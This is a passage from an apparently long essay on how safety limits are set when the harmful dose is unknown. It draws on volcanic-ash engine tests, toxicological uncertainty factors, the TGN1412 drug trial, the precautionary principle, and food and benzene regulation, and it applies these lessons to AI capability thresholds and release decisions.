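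Prata, Kristiansen and colleagues used satellite data and a computer model to reconstruct the 2010 ash cloud, then simulated hourly flights through it on 64 routes from 15 April to 23 May. No flight received a dose above 10, and most received less than 1, largely because the ash was mostly below cruising height. Lowering the cruising altitude of one simulated flight from Iceland to Stockholm from 35,000 feet to 18,500 feet raised its dose from 0.47 to about 33.

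This suggests that most of the cancelled flights would have been safe, but the result depends on how much ash the volcano produced. One estimate of the very fine ash is about 11 million tonnes and another is about 70 million, and nobody has resolved the difference. The reconstruction drew on the work behind the lower estimate. If the higher estimate were right and the extra ash had spread in the same way, every dose would be about six times larger and the worst flights could have exceeded Rolls-Royce's limit.

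### Fourteen hours of ash

In the summer of 2015, US government agencies and engine manufacturers fed volcanic ash into a running jet engine at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The test, VIPR-III, was the third in a NASA-led series called Vehicle Integrated Propulsion Research. The engine was a military F117, from the same family as an airliner engine, mounted on the wing of a parked C-17 transport aircraft (NASA describes the set-up). *Experiment to Test Low Concentration Volcanic-Ash Ingestion by a Jet Engine* (Lekki, Hoying and colleagues, 2015) gives the concentration, running time and mass of ash for each of the five runs. The doses can be calculated from the concentrations and running times.

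| Run | Target concentration (mg per cubic metre) | Minutes | Ash ingested (kg) | Dose (gram-seconds per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1 | 90 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 29 July | 1 | 68 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 31 July | 1 | 269 | 2.2 | 16.1 |
| 4 August | 10 | 175 | 11.0 | 105 |
| 5 August | 10 | 235 | 14.5 | 141 |

The team had predicted that the engine would deteriorate within an hour at 1 milligram and cross a "red line", a limit set by engineers, after three hours at 10. But at 1 milligram its performance did not change significantly in seven hours. At 10 milligrams the fuel flow, pressures and temperatures shifted measurably, but the engine did not cross the red line in nearly seven hours, or at any point in the 14 hours of testing. Glassy deposits formed on the guide vanes and some of the ash was shed, which is consistent with the model. Images from inside the engine suggested to Clarkson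 and Simpson that the deposit had stopped growing, or very nearly stopped, at 10 milligrams.

The two August runs add up to a dose of 246, about sixteen times the proposed limit of 15, but they don't show that the limit is sixteen times too strict. The team tested one engine, on the ground, and engines are usually most vulnerable near the top of a climb or at cruising height. *The Hazard of Volcanic Ash Ingestion* (Lekki, 2017) notes that the experiment was not meant to be enough for certifying engines. The experiment is good evidence that several hours at 1 milligram will not suddenly stop an engine of this kind, but weaker evidence about anything else.

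### The price of a better number

In 2012, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence, Rolls-Royce estimated how long an engine would keep running in a given concentration of ash. According to Clarkson, the estimate was uncertain by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold difference could turn a limit of 20 minutes, which is useless to an airline, into a useful one of over three hours.

The company also estimated that research to partially reduce the uncertainty would cost £1.5 million to £2 million, and that a substantial reduction would cost more than £15 million. Airlines lost the equivalent of £15 million, at the 2013 exchange rate, every two to three hours of the 2010 closures, according to their association.

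So the research looks well worth its cost, at least for the industry as a whole. The case is less clear for a single manufacturer, which would pay for the tests while airlines got most of the benefit, and which might find that its engines were weaker than its rivals'. By October 2024 only one manufacturer had declared how large a dose of ash its engines could take, according to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information Workshop* (2024). Airlines at the workshop wanted to see such figures from the other manufacturers.

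### What forecasters and pilots can detect

Even a perfect engine limit is of little use unless somebody can predict the ash. Prata, Dacre and colleagues ran 600 simulations of one imaginary eruption in Iceland, varying the weather, the height of the plume, the amount of fine ash and other inputs within plausible ranges. The model uncertainty spanned several orders of magnitude, far more than the difference between a dose limit of 6 and one of 15.

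A partial remedy is to plan flights as though all the air between two contours had the ash concentration of the upper one. Clarkson and Simpson recommend this and call it very conservative, since most of that air contains much less ash. It protects an aircraft if forecasts are somewhat too low, but not if the volcano is producing far more ash than anyone thinks.

Pilots can't make up for this by looking out of the window. The lowest concentration at which ash becomes visible ranges from about 0.01 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre, depending on the light and the angle of view. A rule to avoid visible ash may therefore be a thousand times stricter on one flight than on another. Satellites are more consistent and can detect ash down to roughly 0.1 or 0.2 milligrams. But Clarkson and Simpson report that processing the images and getting a message to the crew took more than an hour.

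The bottom of the European scale, 0.2 milligrams, is thus roughly the lowest concentration of ash that satellites can detect. The number is convenient mainly because nobody can reliably establish exposure below it. Engines do seem to tolerate such thin ash for a very long time, but 0.2 milligrams is not known to be the point at which ash becomes harmless.

### Forecasts in milligrams

On 27 November 2025, the ash centres in London and Toulouse began issuing a new kind of forecast, called quantitative volcanic ash information. Older advisories outline where the ash is, at six-hour intervals. The new forecasts estimate the ash concentration at each point of a three-dimensional grid, at three-hour intervals for the next 24 hours. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) sets four thresholds, at 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The forecasts also give the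 probability that the concentration will exceed each threshold.

The old European line at 4 milligrams is not among them. The few airlines approved to fly in ash up to that concentration can work out the line from the grid, but they don't get a ready-made probability for it.

These probabilities leave out uncertainty about the eruption itself. The London centre runs its model with 18 versions of the weather forecast, and the Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Forecasts* explains that a probability of 50% means half of the weather scenarios lead to ash above the threshold. If all 18 runs start from the same wrong estimate of the eruption, they may agree with one another and still be wrong, so a forecast of 0% or 100% is less certain than it looks.

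A real eruption tested the system four days before its launch. Hayli Gubbi, an Ethiopian volcano that had been dormant for more than 8,000 years, sent ash up to 50,000 feet on 23 November 2025. Toulouse issued its first quantitative forecasts for a live event, and London's trial results largely agreed with them. ICAO's *Combined APAC VAAC Management Report* (2026) calls the results very encouraging, but warns that good forecasts are hard to produce because many volcanoes have no observatory to describe what they are emitting. The agreement between the two centres is only mildly reassuring, since both could be wrong about what the volcano emitted.

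The Met Office's *Clearing the air* estimates that, with the new service, a repeat of the Eyjafjallajökull eruption would cause half the disruption of April 2010. That depends on airlines and regulators using the forecasts to allow flights through thin ash. At the time of ICAO's 2024 workshop, many airlines and the United States still had a policy of avoiding ash, and participants expected that pilots and dispatchers would have to unlearn years of practice. Airlines can start with a smaller change, using the forecasts to fly closer to the edge of an ash cloud.

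ICAO recommended that the other seven centres start on 26 November 2026, but it does not expect to make the service mandatory until late 2030. Tokyo reported in July 2026 that it would start only after a system update due in early 2028. Darwin and Wellington still planned to start in November, and the centres in the Americas were at various stages of development. It is unclear how many centres started on time. The service matters more at Darwin and Washington than at London and Toulouse, which started first, because Darwin and Washington issued about 11,250 of the world's 13,771 ash advisories in 2025, while London and Toulouse together issued 132.

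## How do toxicology and medicine set a limit when the harmful dose is unknown?

Researchers may not deliberately harm people to find out what dose of a chemical is dangerous, so for seventy years toxicologists have set limits for food additives and pesticides without knowing that dose. They usually start by giving groups of animals, such as rats, different doses of a chemical. The highest dose at which they find no harm is called the "no observed adverse effect level". They then divide that dose by uncertainty factors, which are meant to account for what they could not learn from the experiment. The result is an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

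### Where the hundred comes from

The standard factor is 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it in 1954, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*. An expert committee of the United Nations food and health agencies adopted it a few years later. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) describe the number as arbitrary in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. The committee expected it to cover many unknowns, including differences between species, illness among consumers, errors in estimating how much people eat, and additives that make one another more harmful.

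Toxicologists now explain the factor of 100 as 10 × 10. People may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and some people may be ten times as sensitive as the average person. Martin and colleagues date this explanation to the 1970s and early 1980s, well after the number itself was in use, when the allowance for mixtures of chemicals also disappeared. The toxicologist Renwick later split each ten into one part for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and another for how strongly the tissues react. He had data on only a few drugs and artificial sweeteners, and these could have justified a full ten for species differences in absorption and clearance alone. He chose values that still multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

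The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed its uncertainty factors in October 2026 and kept the factor of 100. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an international group re-examine the basis for this number, because it is used worldwide and EFSA could not sensibly change it alone. Even an arbitrary factor is useful if everyone shares it, because a company that wants a smaller one must produce data on its own chemical.

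Toxicologists cannot easily say how much protection the factor provides. They generally aim for no more than one extra case of harm per 100,000 to one million people, but no animal experiment is large enough to detect a risk that small. Martin and colleagues point out that different methods of extrapolating down to that risk can give doses that differ by several orders of magnitude.

### A worked example, and a better starting point

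Isoeugenol is a flavouring that is also used to anaesthetise fish, so European regulators needed a limit for people who eat the fish. In the key animal study, even 75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day was linked to liver tumours, which left regulators without a harmless dose to start from. They divided the 75 milligrams by the usual safety factor of 100, then by two because that dose was harmful, and by another five because tumours are serious and the study had deficiencies. Dividing by 1,000 in total gave a limit of 75 *micrograms* per kilogram per day, or about 5 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

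The size of the extra factors is partly a matter of judgement. For pulegone, another flavouring, *Risk Assessment of Pulegone in Foods Based on Benchmark Dose–Response Modeling* explains that a starting dose of 37.5 milligrams could be divided by anything from 300 to 1,000, which gives limits from 125 down to 37.5 micrograms.

A more serious criticism is that the starting dose depends on how many animals were tested. Suppose a dose harms one animal in ten. If researchers give it to ten animals, there is a 35% chance that none will be harmed (0.9 to the tenth power). With 50 animals, the chance is about 0.5%. A small, cheap study is therefore more likely to find a harmful dose harmless, and the company that ran it gets a higher limit. Martin and colleagues report that some "no effect" levels are compatible with effects as large as 25%.

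The benchmark dose is meant to remove this reward for weak studies. Toxicologists first choose a small but meaningful effect, such as tumours in an extra 10% of animals. They fit dose-response curves to all the results, not just the highest harmless dose, and find the dose at which the curves predict that effect. They then calculate a range of plausible values for this dose and use the bottom of the range as their starting point. A small or noisy study gives a wide range, which leads to a stricter limit. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) confirms this as EFSA's preferred method and recommends averaging over a set of curves, because curves that fit the data equally well may disagree at low doses.

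*Risk Assessment of Isoeugenol in Food Based on Benchmark Dose—Response Modeling* reworked the fish example this way. The starting dose fell from 75 milligrams to about 8. The total factor was 500 because the extra doubling was no longer needed, but the limit still fell to 16 micrograms per kilogram per day, almost five times stricter. Estimated exposure in Europe is 2.35 micrograms, so the change made no practical difference to consumers.

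### A default limit for untested chemicals

Food contains traces of many substances that nobody has tested on animals, such as impurities and breakdown products. For these, toxicologists can use the threshold of toxicological concern, a default limit based on how toxic other chemicals have turned out to be.

The calculation uses a database of 613 chemicals with 2,941 no-effect levels. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, describe the steps:

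1. Sort the chemicals into three classes, using 33 questions that mostly concern their structure. Class I chemicals are simple and the body breaks them down easily, while Class III chemicals have structures that may suggest toxicity.
2. For each chemical, take the lowest no-effect level found in any species, in either sex and for any kind of harm. Divide it by three if it came from a shorter study.
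3. In each class, find the 5th percentile, the level that 95% of the chemicals exceed.
4. Divide by 100.

In Class III, the 5th percentile is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram per day, and the default limit is one hundredth of that, or 1.5 micrograms. Two groups of chemicals have stricter limits.

| Group | Limit (micrograms per kg per day) | For a 60 kg person (micrograms per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 30 | 1,800 |
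| Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (many are pesticides) | 0.3 | 18 |
| Chemicals that may damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

People who use this method accept that some chemicals will be more toxic than the default assumes. If untested chemicals resemble the tested ones, about one in twenty will have a no-effect level below the 5th percentile, and for those the margin is less than 100. Class II has only 28 chemicals, so its 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. In 2012 EFSA's scientists advised against using the Class II limit for this reason, but they later accepted it again.

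If a class of chemicals is too broad, a limit calculated for the whole class can be too high for some of its members. The 5th percentile for organophosphates was about a tenth of that for other chemicals that damage the nervous system, so a single limit for the whole group would have been too high for organophosphates. Researchers noticed this only because they already had data on organophosphates.

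The default is therefore only for screening. To use it, assessors must know the chemical's structure and be able to estimate how much of it people consume. They cannot use it where European food law requires toxicity tests, or where there are already enough data for a proper assessment. Some kinds of chemical, including inorganic ones, are excluded altogether. *Derivation of New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Values for Exposure via Inhalation* gives two reasons for such exclusions: the database contains nothing comparable, or a standard assessment is more appropriate. If exposure exceeds the limit, assessors need another method to decide whether the chemical is dangerous.

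### Six volunteers in London

Drug developers have a harder problem, because they eventually have to give a new drug to a person. The first dose must be low enough to be safe, and until 2006 they usually calculated it much as toxicologists calculate a food limit.

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It directly activated immune cells called T cells by attaching to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Experiments in rodents suggested that it mainly activated the T cells that restrain immune reactions.

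Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, explains how TeGenero chose its starting dose. The no-effect level in animals was 50 milligrams per kilogram, equivalent to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans after adjusting for body size. FDA guidance called for a safety factor of at least 10. TeGenero used 160, which was cautious by the standards of the time. This gave a starting dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times lower than the dose the animals had tolerated.

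At 8 am on 13 March 2006, staff at a private trials unit in the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London began giving infusions to eight healthy men, one every ten minutes. Six received the drug and two salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the men, reports that five of the six developed severe headaches, typically an hour after their infusion. For the first volunteer, that would have been 9 am, just when the sixth man was due to receive the drug.

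The men then developed back pain, vomiting or diarrhoea, and fevers of about 40°C, and after about four hours their blood pressure fell. They had a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that drive inflammation. After 12 hours one man went into intensive care with failing lungs, and the others followed about four hours later. All six needed dialysis, and two needed mechanical ventilation. The most seriously ill man spent 21 days in intensive care and had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. All six survived, though *Living in LALA land* notes that some were permanently injured.

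The drug was not contaminated, and the unit had followed the approved plan. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter sent to the ethics committee beforehand, on TeGenero's notepaper, in which an immunologist called the risk of a cytokine storm "low" but not impossible. The committee did not question the plan to dose eight people within two hours, and the regulator's medical assessor did not question the intervals between infusions.

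### Why the animals misled

The monkeys' cells did not respond to TGN1412, although the monkeys had looked like a good model. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared CD28 in 25 monkeys with the human version and found that the part outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, was identical. TGN1412 also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well.

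The likely reason is a difference in effector memory cells, a type of T cell that develops after an infection and reacts quickly to the next one. In laboratory tests on human cells, these were the main source of the cytokines released in response to the drug. According to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, the corresponding cells in macaques lose their CD28 as they mature, so the drug has nothing to attach to. Laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they don't develop these cells. This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers also underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different receptors.

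Dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 did not protect the volunteers because the monkeys did not have the dangerous reaction. It would have worked if people had reacted to the drug as monkeys do, only more strongly. When a drug does no visible harm to animals at any dose, the "no-effect level" is just the highest dose the researchers chose to test. If TeGenero had given monkeys ten times as much and again seen no harm, the same arithmetic would have permitted a starting dose ten times higher.

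A margin protects against misjudging the size of a known effect. It is unreliable when the proxy misses the effect altogether, because the proxy then gives no basis for choosing the margin's size. The ash limit was an easier case because engineers knew that ash could stop an engine. Rolls-Royce had overestimated the ash concentration in the 1980s encounters by a factor of ten, but the margin was wide enough to cover the mistake.

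### Starting from the lowest active dose

An industry task force that included Sims proposed setting the first dose at the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose thought to be active. Sims asks why anyone would instead "start with the highest dose you think is safe". The MABEL depends on what the drug is supposed to do in people, and human cells in a laboratory can provide much of the evidence for it.

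For TGN1412, the calculation needs little more than the drug's concentration in the blood and how tightly it binds to CD28. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram is 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration *C* of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre. The drug's binding constant *K*, the concentration at which it occupies half of its targets, is about 1.9. As a rough approximation, the share of CD28 molecules it occupies is

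*C*/(*C* + *K*) = 18.7/(18.7 + 1.9) ≈ 0.9

So the supposedly tiny first dose would have occupied about 90% of its targets. That can be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switched its receptor on. Sims suggests aiming for 10% instead, which requires a concentration of *K*/9 and a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. A separate estimate, from laboratory tests of a closely related antibody on human T cells, gave 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. The lower figure is a hundredth of the volunteers' dose and 1/50,000 of the animals' no-effect level, a factor nobody could have derived from the animal data.

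MABEL's own weakness is that developers must understand how the drug works. Sims warns that the method has no simple formula and that each drug must be assessed separately. If a drug has a second effect that nobody has thought of, tests designed around the first may miss it, much as the monkey tests did.

The drug later returned to human trials as TAB08. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reported that the drug completed an early trial in 2013 without adverse effects.

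### One volunteer first

Even a well-chosen starting dose can be wrong, and researchers eventually have to raise it to learn what the drug does. The British government's expert group on the disaster therefore recommended giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and waiting before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. This would not have protected the first volunteer at Northwick Park, but it would probably have protected the other five, and the delay would have had little downside.

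The Royal Statistical Society found much less evidence on first trials of antibodies than on those of conventional chemical drugs. The British regulator's review of its approvals since May 2004 covered only 40 first trials of antibodies. Even if all 40 had gone perfectly, the true risk of disaster could still have been as high as 7% per trial (at the 95% confidence level). Some in the industry nevertheless thought the existing rules were adequate. Sir Colin Dollery, who co-chaired the industry task force, said there had been "tens of thousands of such trials without any major incident" (PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*), but most of those trials were of conventional chemical drugs.

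In response to TGN1412, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted a guideline in 2007 for potentially high-risk drugs. The revision, EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018 and applies to new chemical and biological drugs generally. It lets developers base the starting dose on MABEL, on the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect, or on the animal no-effect level, depending on how uncertain they are about the drug and the animals' relevance to humans. For healthy volunteers, the dose should normally be below the one expected to have a pharmacological effect.

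The revision also extends the caution to later doses. Normally one volunteer in every group, not just the first group, receives the drug before the others, since the dose-response curve may suddenly become steep. Researchers review the results before treating the rest of the group, and again before raising the dose. They must also decide in advance what will make them stop. At a minimum, dosing stops if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or if two in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones. If a dose triggers the rule against further increases, researchers may not repeat it. Setting these rules beforehand makes it harder for a sponsor with money at stake to explain away a bad result.

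### What AI has and lacks

Uncertainty factors are hard to carry over to AI, because capability has no scale on which dividing by 100 makes sense. The benchmark dose is a more useful precedent, because greater uncertainty leads to a stricter limit. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had tested a model only briefly might have to assume the highest capability the model could plausibly have, which would give the developer a reason to test it properly.

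A default limit like the threshold of toxicological concern requires a large collection of cases in which the harmful level is known. Developers have scores for many models, but no data on how high a score has to be before a catastrophe becomes likely. A new frontier model may also be unlike any earlier model, and toxicologists don't apply the default limit to chemicals that are unlike those in their collection. The approach makes more sense for weak models, because a regulator could exempt those that are much less capable than models the public has used for years without anyone finding a serious problem.

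Using MABEL requires some understanding of how the harm would occur, and a test that includes the part of the process that matters. AI developers can partly meet these requirements by measuring uplift, the extra success that people gain from a model compared with the best other tools available. A threshold based on MABEL would take effect at the first sign of meaningful uplift, without waiting for evidence of harm. But if the test leaves out the step where real attackers get stuck, it could miss the danger, as the monkey tests did, and a wider margin on the score might not help.

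Staged dosing is the easiest method to copy. A developer can give a model to a few vetted users before the public, and can withdraw it if the weights have been kept private. However, harm is easier to detect in a drug trial, because the person who takes the drug is the one who falls ill, often within hours and under medical observation. Someone who uses a model to build a weapon may take months and will try to hide it, and the victims will be other people. Vetted users are also the people least likely to build one. A month without reported harm after a limited release would therefore be weak evidence about how dangerous the model is when malicious people can use it.

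## When is a zero limit justified, and who should have to prove harm?

If a month without reported harm proves little, someone has to decide what to do until there is better evidence. The most cautious option is to forbid a suspected hazard until its makers prove it safe. This is one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a danger before they are sure it is real. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that versions of the principle appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ widely in how much caution they require.

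### The argument for precaution

The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment from 1992, contains one of the milder versions. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. The activity could do severe or irreversible harm.
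2. The evidence cannot yet settle whether it will.
3. The cost of taking precautions, or of waiting, is tolerable.

So people should take the precautions now, without waiting for proof.

The first premise matters because the usual way to get proof is to let the harm happen. That may be acceptable for a minor rash, but not for an epidemic. The second premise requires genuine uncertainty, with some scientific reason to take the danger seriously. Otherwise anyone could block an activity just by imagining a disaster. The third premise is the easiest to overlook. It has to cover everything people give up by being careful. Waiting is also much easier to justify if someone uses the time to find out more. Airlines avoided all ash for decades, but hardly anyone used that time to find out how much ash an engine could take.

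Stronger versions drop some of these conditions. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein uses a classification by another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions of the principle. The AI examples here are illustrations.

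| Version | Rule when the danger is uncertain | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no reason to rule out regulation | Adding safeguards before tests are conclusive |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level where harm is known or predicted | Acting well before a model reaches the feared capability |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection available unless the risk is shown to be negligible | The strongest practical security for every frontier model |
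| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the risk is shown to be negligible | No release until the developer has shown the model is safe |

A zero limit belongs in the last row. The three premises support the first row fairly easily, but a ban requires a much stronger third premise because it usually means giving up more than the other measures do.

### Precautions have risks too

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands certainty before anyone regulates it. He rejects the strong version, under which any plausible risk calls for strict regulation whatever the cost. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all" because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both.

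Precautions can themselves cause harm. In drug approval, the most familiar example, years of extra testing protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Around 2001 the government was considering cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost over $200 million a year. The stricter limit might save more than 100 lives a year or as few as five, so the cost per life saved could be anywhere from about $2 million to $40 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also worried that the expense would close some local water systems, and that their customers would then dig private wells, where the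 water could contain even more arsenic.

Sunstein gives a mostly psychological explanation for why people think the principle tells them what to do. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never received, and they notice the hazard under discussion more than the hazards a ban would create. They therefore apply the principle to one risk and forget the others.

One reply is that the objection does not apply to the three-premise argument, because the third premise already accounts for the risks of the precaution. The philosopher Daniel Steel has turned this into a consistency test, under which no version of the principle should recommend a precaution that it would also forbid because of the precaution's own risks. This avoids the paralysis, but somebody still has to judge which risks are serious enough to count.

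Another reply is that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Holding back a model for three months mostly means losing three months of use, but nobody can take back published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for catastrophes in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. The risks are less unequal when delay also leads to deaths, as it would if the model helped researchers find cures or defend hospitals against hackers.

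Defenders of precaution also point to past cases in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers. Sunstein cites a collection of such case studies, including asbestos and the drug DES. These cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often it is, because the editors were looking for failures to act.

### The cost rule when nobody knows the odds

When there are risks on both sides, the next step is to compare their sizes. A safeguard is worthwhile when *p* × *H*, the chance of danger times the loss avoided, is greater than its cost, *C*. To meet Sunstein's objection, *C* has to be the full cost, including any harm the safeguard does.

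Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year, including the useful work it blocks. If the model is dangerous, people will use it to do $10 billion of damage, and the filter will prevent half of that. *H* is then $5 billion, and the filter is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.4% ($20 million divided by $5 billion). If the filter also delays medical research worth $30 million, *C* rises to $50 million and the break-even probability rises to 1%.

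When *p* is unknown, the rule can support either choice on the same evidence, depending on how the developer averages the estimates of *p*. If one adviser puts *p* at 0.01% and another at 5%, the filter's expected benefit is $500,000 by the first estimate and $250 million by the second. The developer might take the ordinary average of the two probabilities, about 2.5%, which makes the filter worth $125 million and an easy choice. Or it might take the geometric average, which is common for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. That gives about 0.22%, which makes the filter worth only $11 million, less than it costs.

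In this form, the rule also treats the decision as a one-time choice. Suppose a developer expects publishing a model's weights to bring $100 million of benefit, with a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so publishing now is worth $50 million on balance. Now suppose a three-month delay would cost $10 million and allow tests that reliably reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, and the plan would be worth about $89.5 million (99.5% of $100 million, less the $10 million). Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately passes the cost rule. If the tests would reveal nothing, however, the delay would waste $10 million.

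It can also be reasonable to accept a certain loss somewhat larger than the expected loss in order to avoid a disaster. Sunstein notes that most people would choose a certain loss of $20 over a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People buy insurance for the same reason. This supports a modest premium for safety, but it doesn't establish how large the premium should be when the possible loss is a pandemic.

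Regulators have faced these difficulties with food, factory air and radiation, and they dealt with them in very different ways.

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 the United States Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before selling it. Under the law's Delaney Clause, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose.

This rule was reasonable at the time. Scientists had no accepted way to find a safe dose of a carcinogen, and Congress presumably thought the country could do without a few colourings and preservatives. Scientists knew of few carcinogens, and chemists could often detect residues only down to around one part per million, so in practice "zero" meant below the detection limit.

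Chemists then learned to detect much smaller amounts. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, and for some substances parts per trillion. A food with no detectable carcinogen in 1958 might now have one, although the food itself had not changed. When the detection limit falls from one part per million to one part per billion, a zero limit becomes a thousand times stricter, even if no one decided to tighten it.

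The animal tests also caused trouble by making a fairly harmless sweetener look dangerous, the reverse of what happened when tests on monkeys made the drug TGN1412 look safe. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban saccharin, then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, after rats on very high doses developed bladder tumours. The public objected, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that the rats' tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

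As Sunstein notes, the FDA tried to soften the clause by interpreting it to ban only carcinogens that posed a risk of more than one in a million. A federal appeals court rejected this approach for colour additives in 1987. One of the two dyes in the case had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. The court agreed that this risk was trivial but held that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks.

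For pesticides, the clause could even make food more dangerous. It covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, so it could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more harmful one. In 1992 another appeals court ruled that the EPA could not make exceptions for pesticides either. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which regulators generally take to mean a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about one in a million. Congress also required an extra tenfold safety margin for children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. That put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a smaller margin, without requiring them to prove zero risk.

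The clause still applies to other additives. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for synthetic pulegone, the flavouring for which toxicologists had calculated possible safe intakes, even though it said that manufacturers' use of the flavouring posed no risk to public health. Mint, which naturally contains pulegone, remained legal.

A rule that an AI model must give no help at all with weapons would have the same flaw as the Delaney clause. Almost any capable model can explain some chemistry, and as testers get better at elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), they will find that models that passed earlier tests can give some help. A limit on *significant* help is vaguer, but it doesn't become stricter just because testing improves.

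### Benzene and the demand for proof

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited it to 10 parts per million in workplace air. After researchers found high rates of leukaemia among workers who had handled benzene in Ohio factories, OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million in 1978. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry.

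The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the new limit down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens held in the main opinion that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that OSHA had to show the old limit left workers facing a *significant* risk before tightening it. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

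OSHA restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with a quantitative estimate of the risk. It calculated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk that Stevens had suggested might be significant. At 1 part per million it still expected about 10 deaths per 1,000, so the limit was far from eliminating the risk. OSHA didn't set it lower because it didn't consider a lower limit feasible.

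William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that between 30 and 490 people would eventually die of leukaemia because of workplace exposures to benzene above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987. The range is wide because both the exposures and the effects of low doses were uncertain. Even 30 deaths would be a serious loss from a delay that ended in 1987 with the same limit regulators had set in 1978.

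The Court does not deserve all the blame for this. OSHA did not propose a replacement until 1985, and a risk estimate need not take five years. The requirement to show significant risk also had a benefit, since it forced the agency to work out how dangerous benzene was instead of treating all carcinogens alike. Stevens also allowed OSHA to act without certainty and to make cautious assumptions that risked protecting workers too much rather than too little.

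OSHA could eventually meet the Court's demand because researchers had death records for workers who had breathed benzene decades earlier. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. If a regulator had to show significant risk from observed deaths before restricting a model, it could act only after the first catastrophe. To act earlier, it would need permission to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much a model helps novices in the laboratory.

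### Radiation: no safe dose, but a limit anyway

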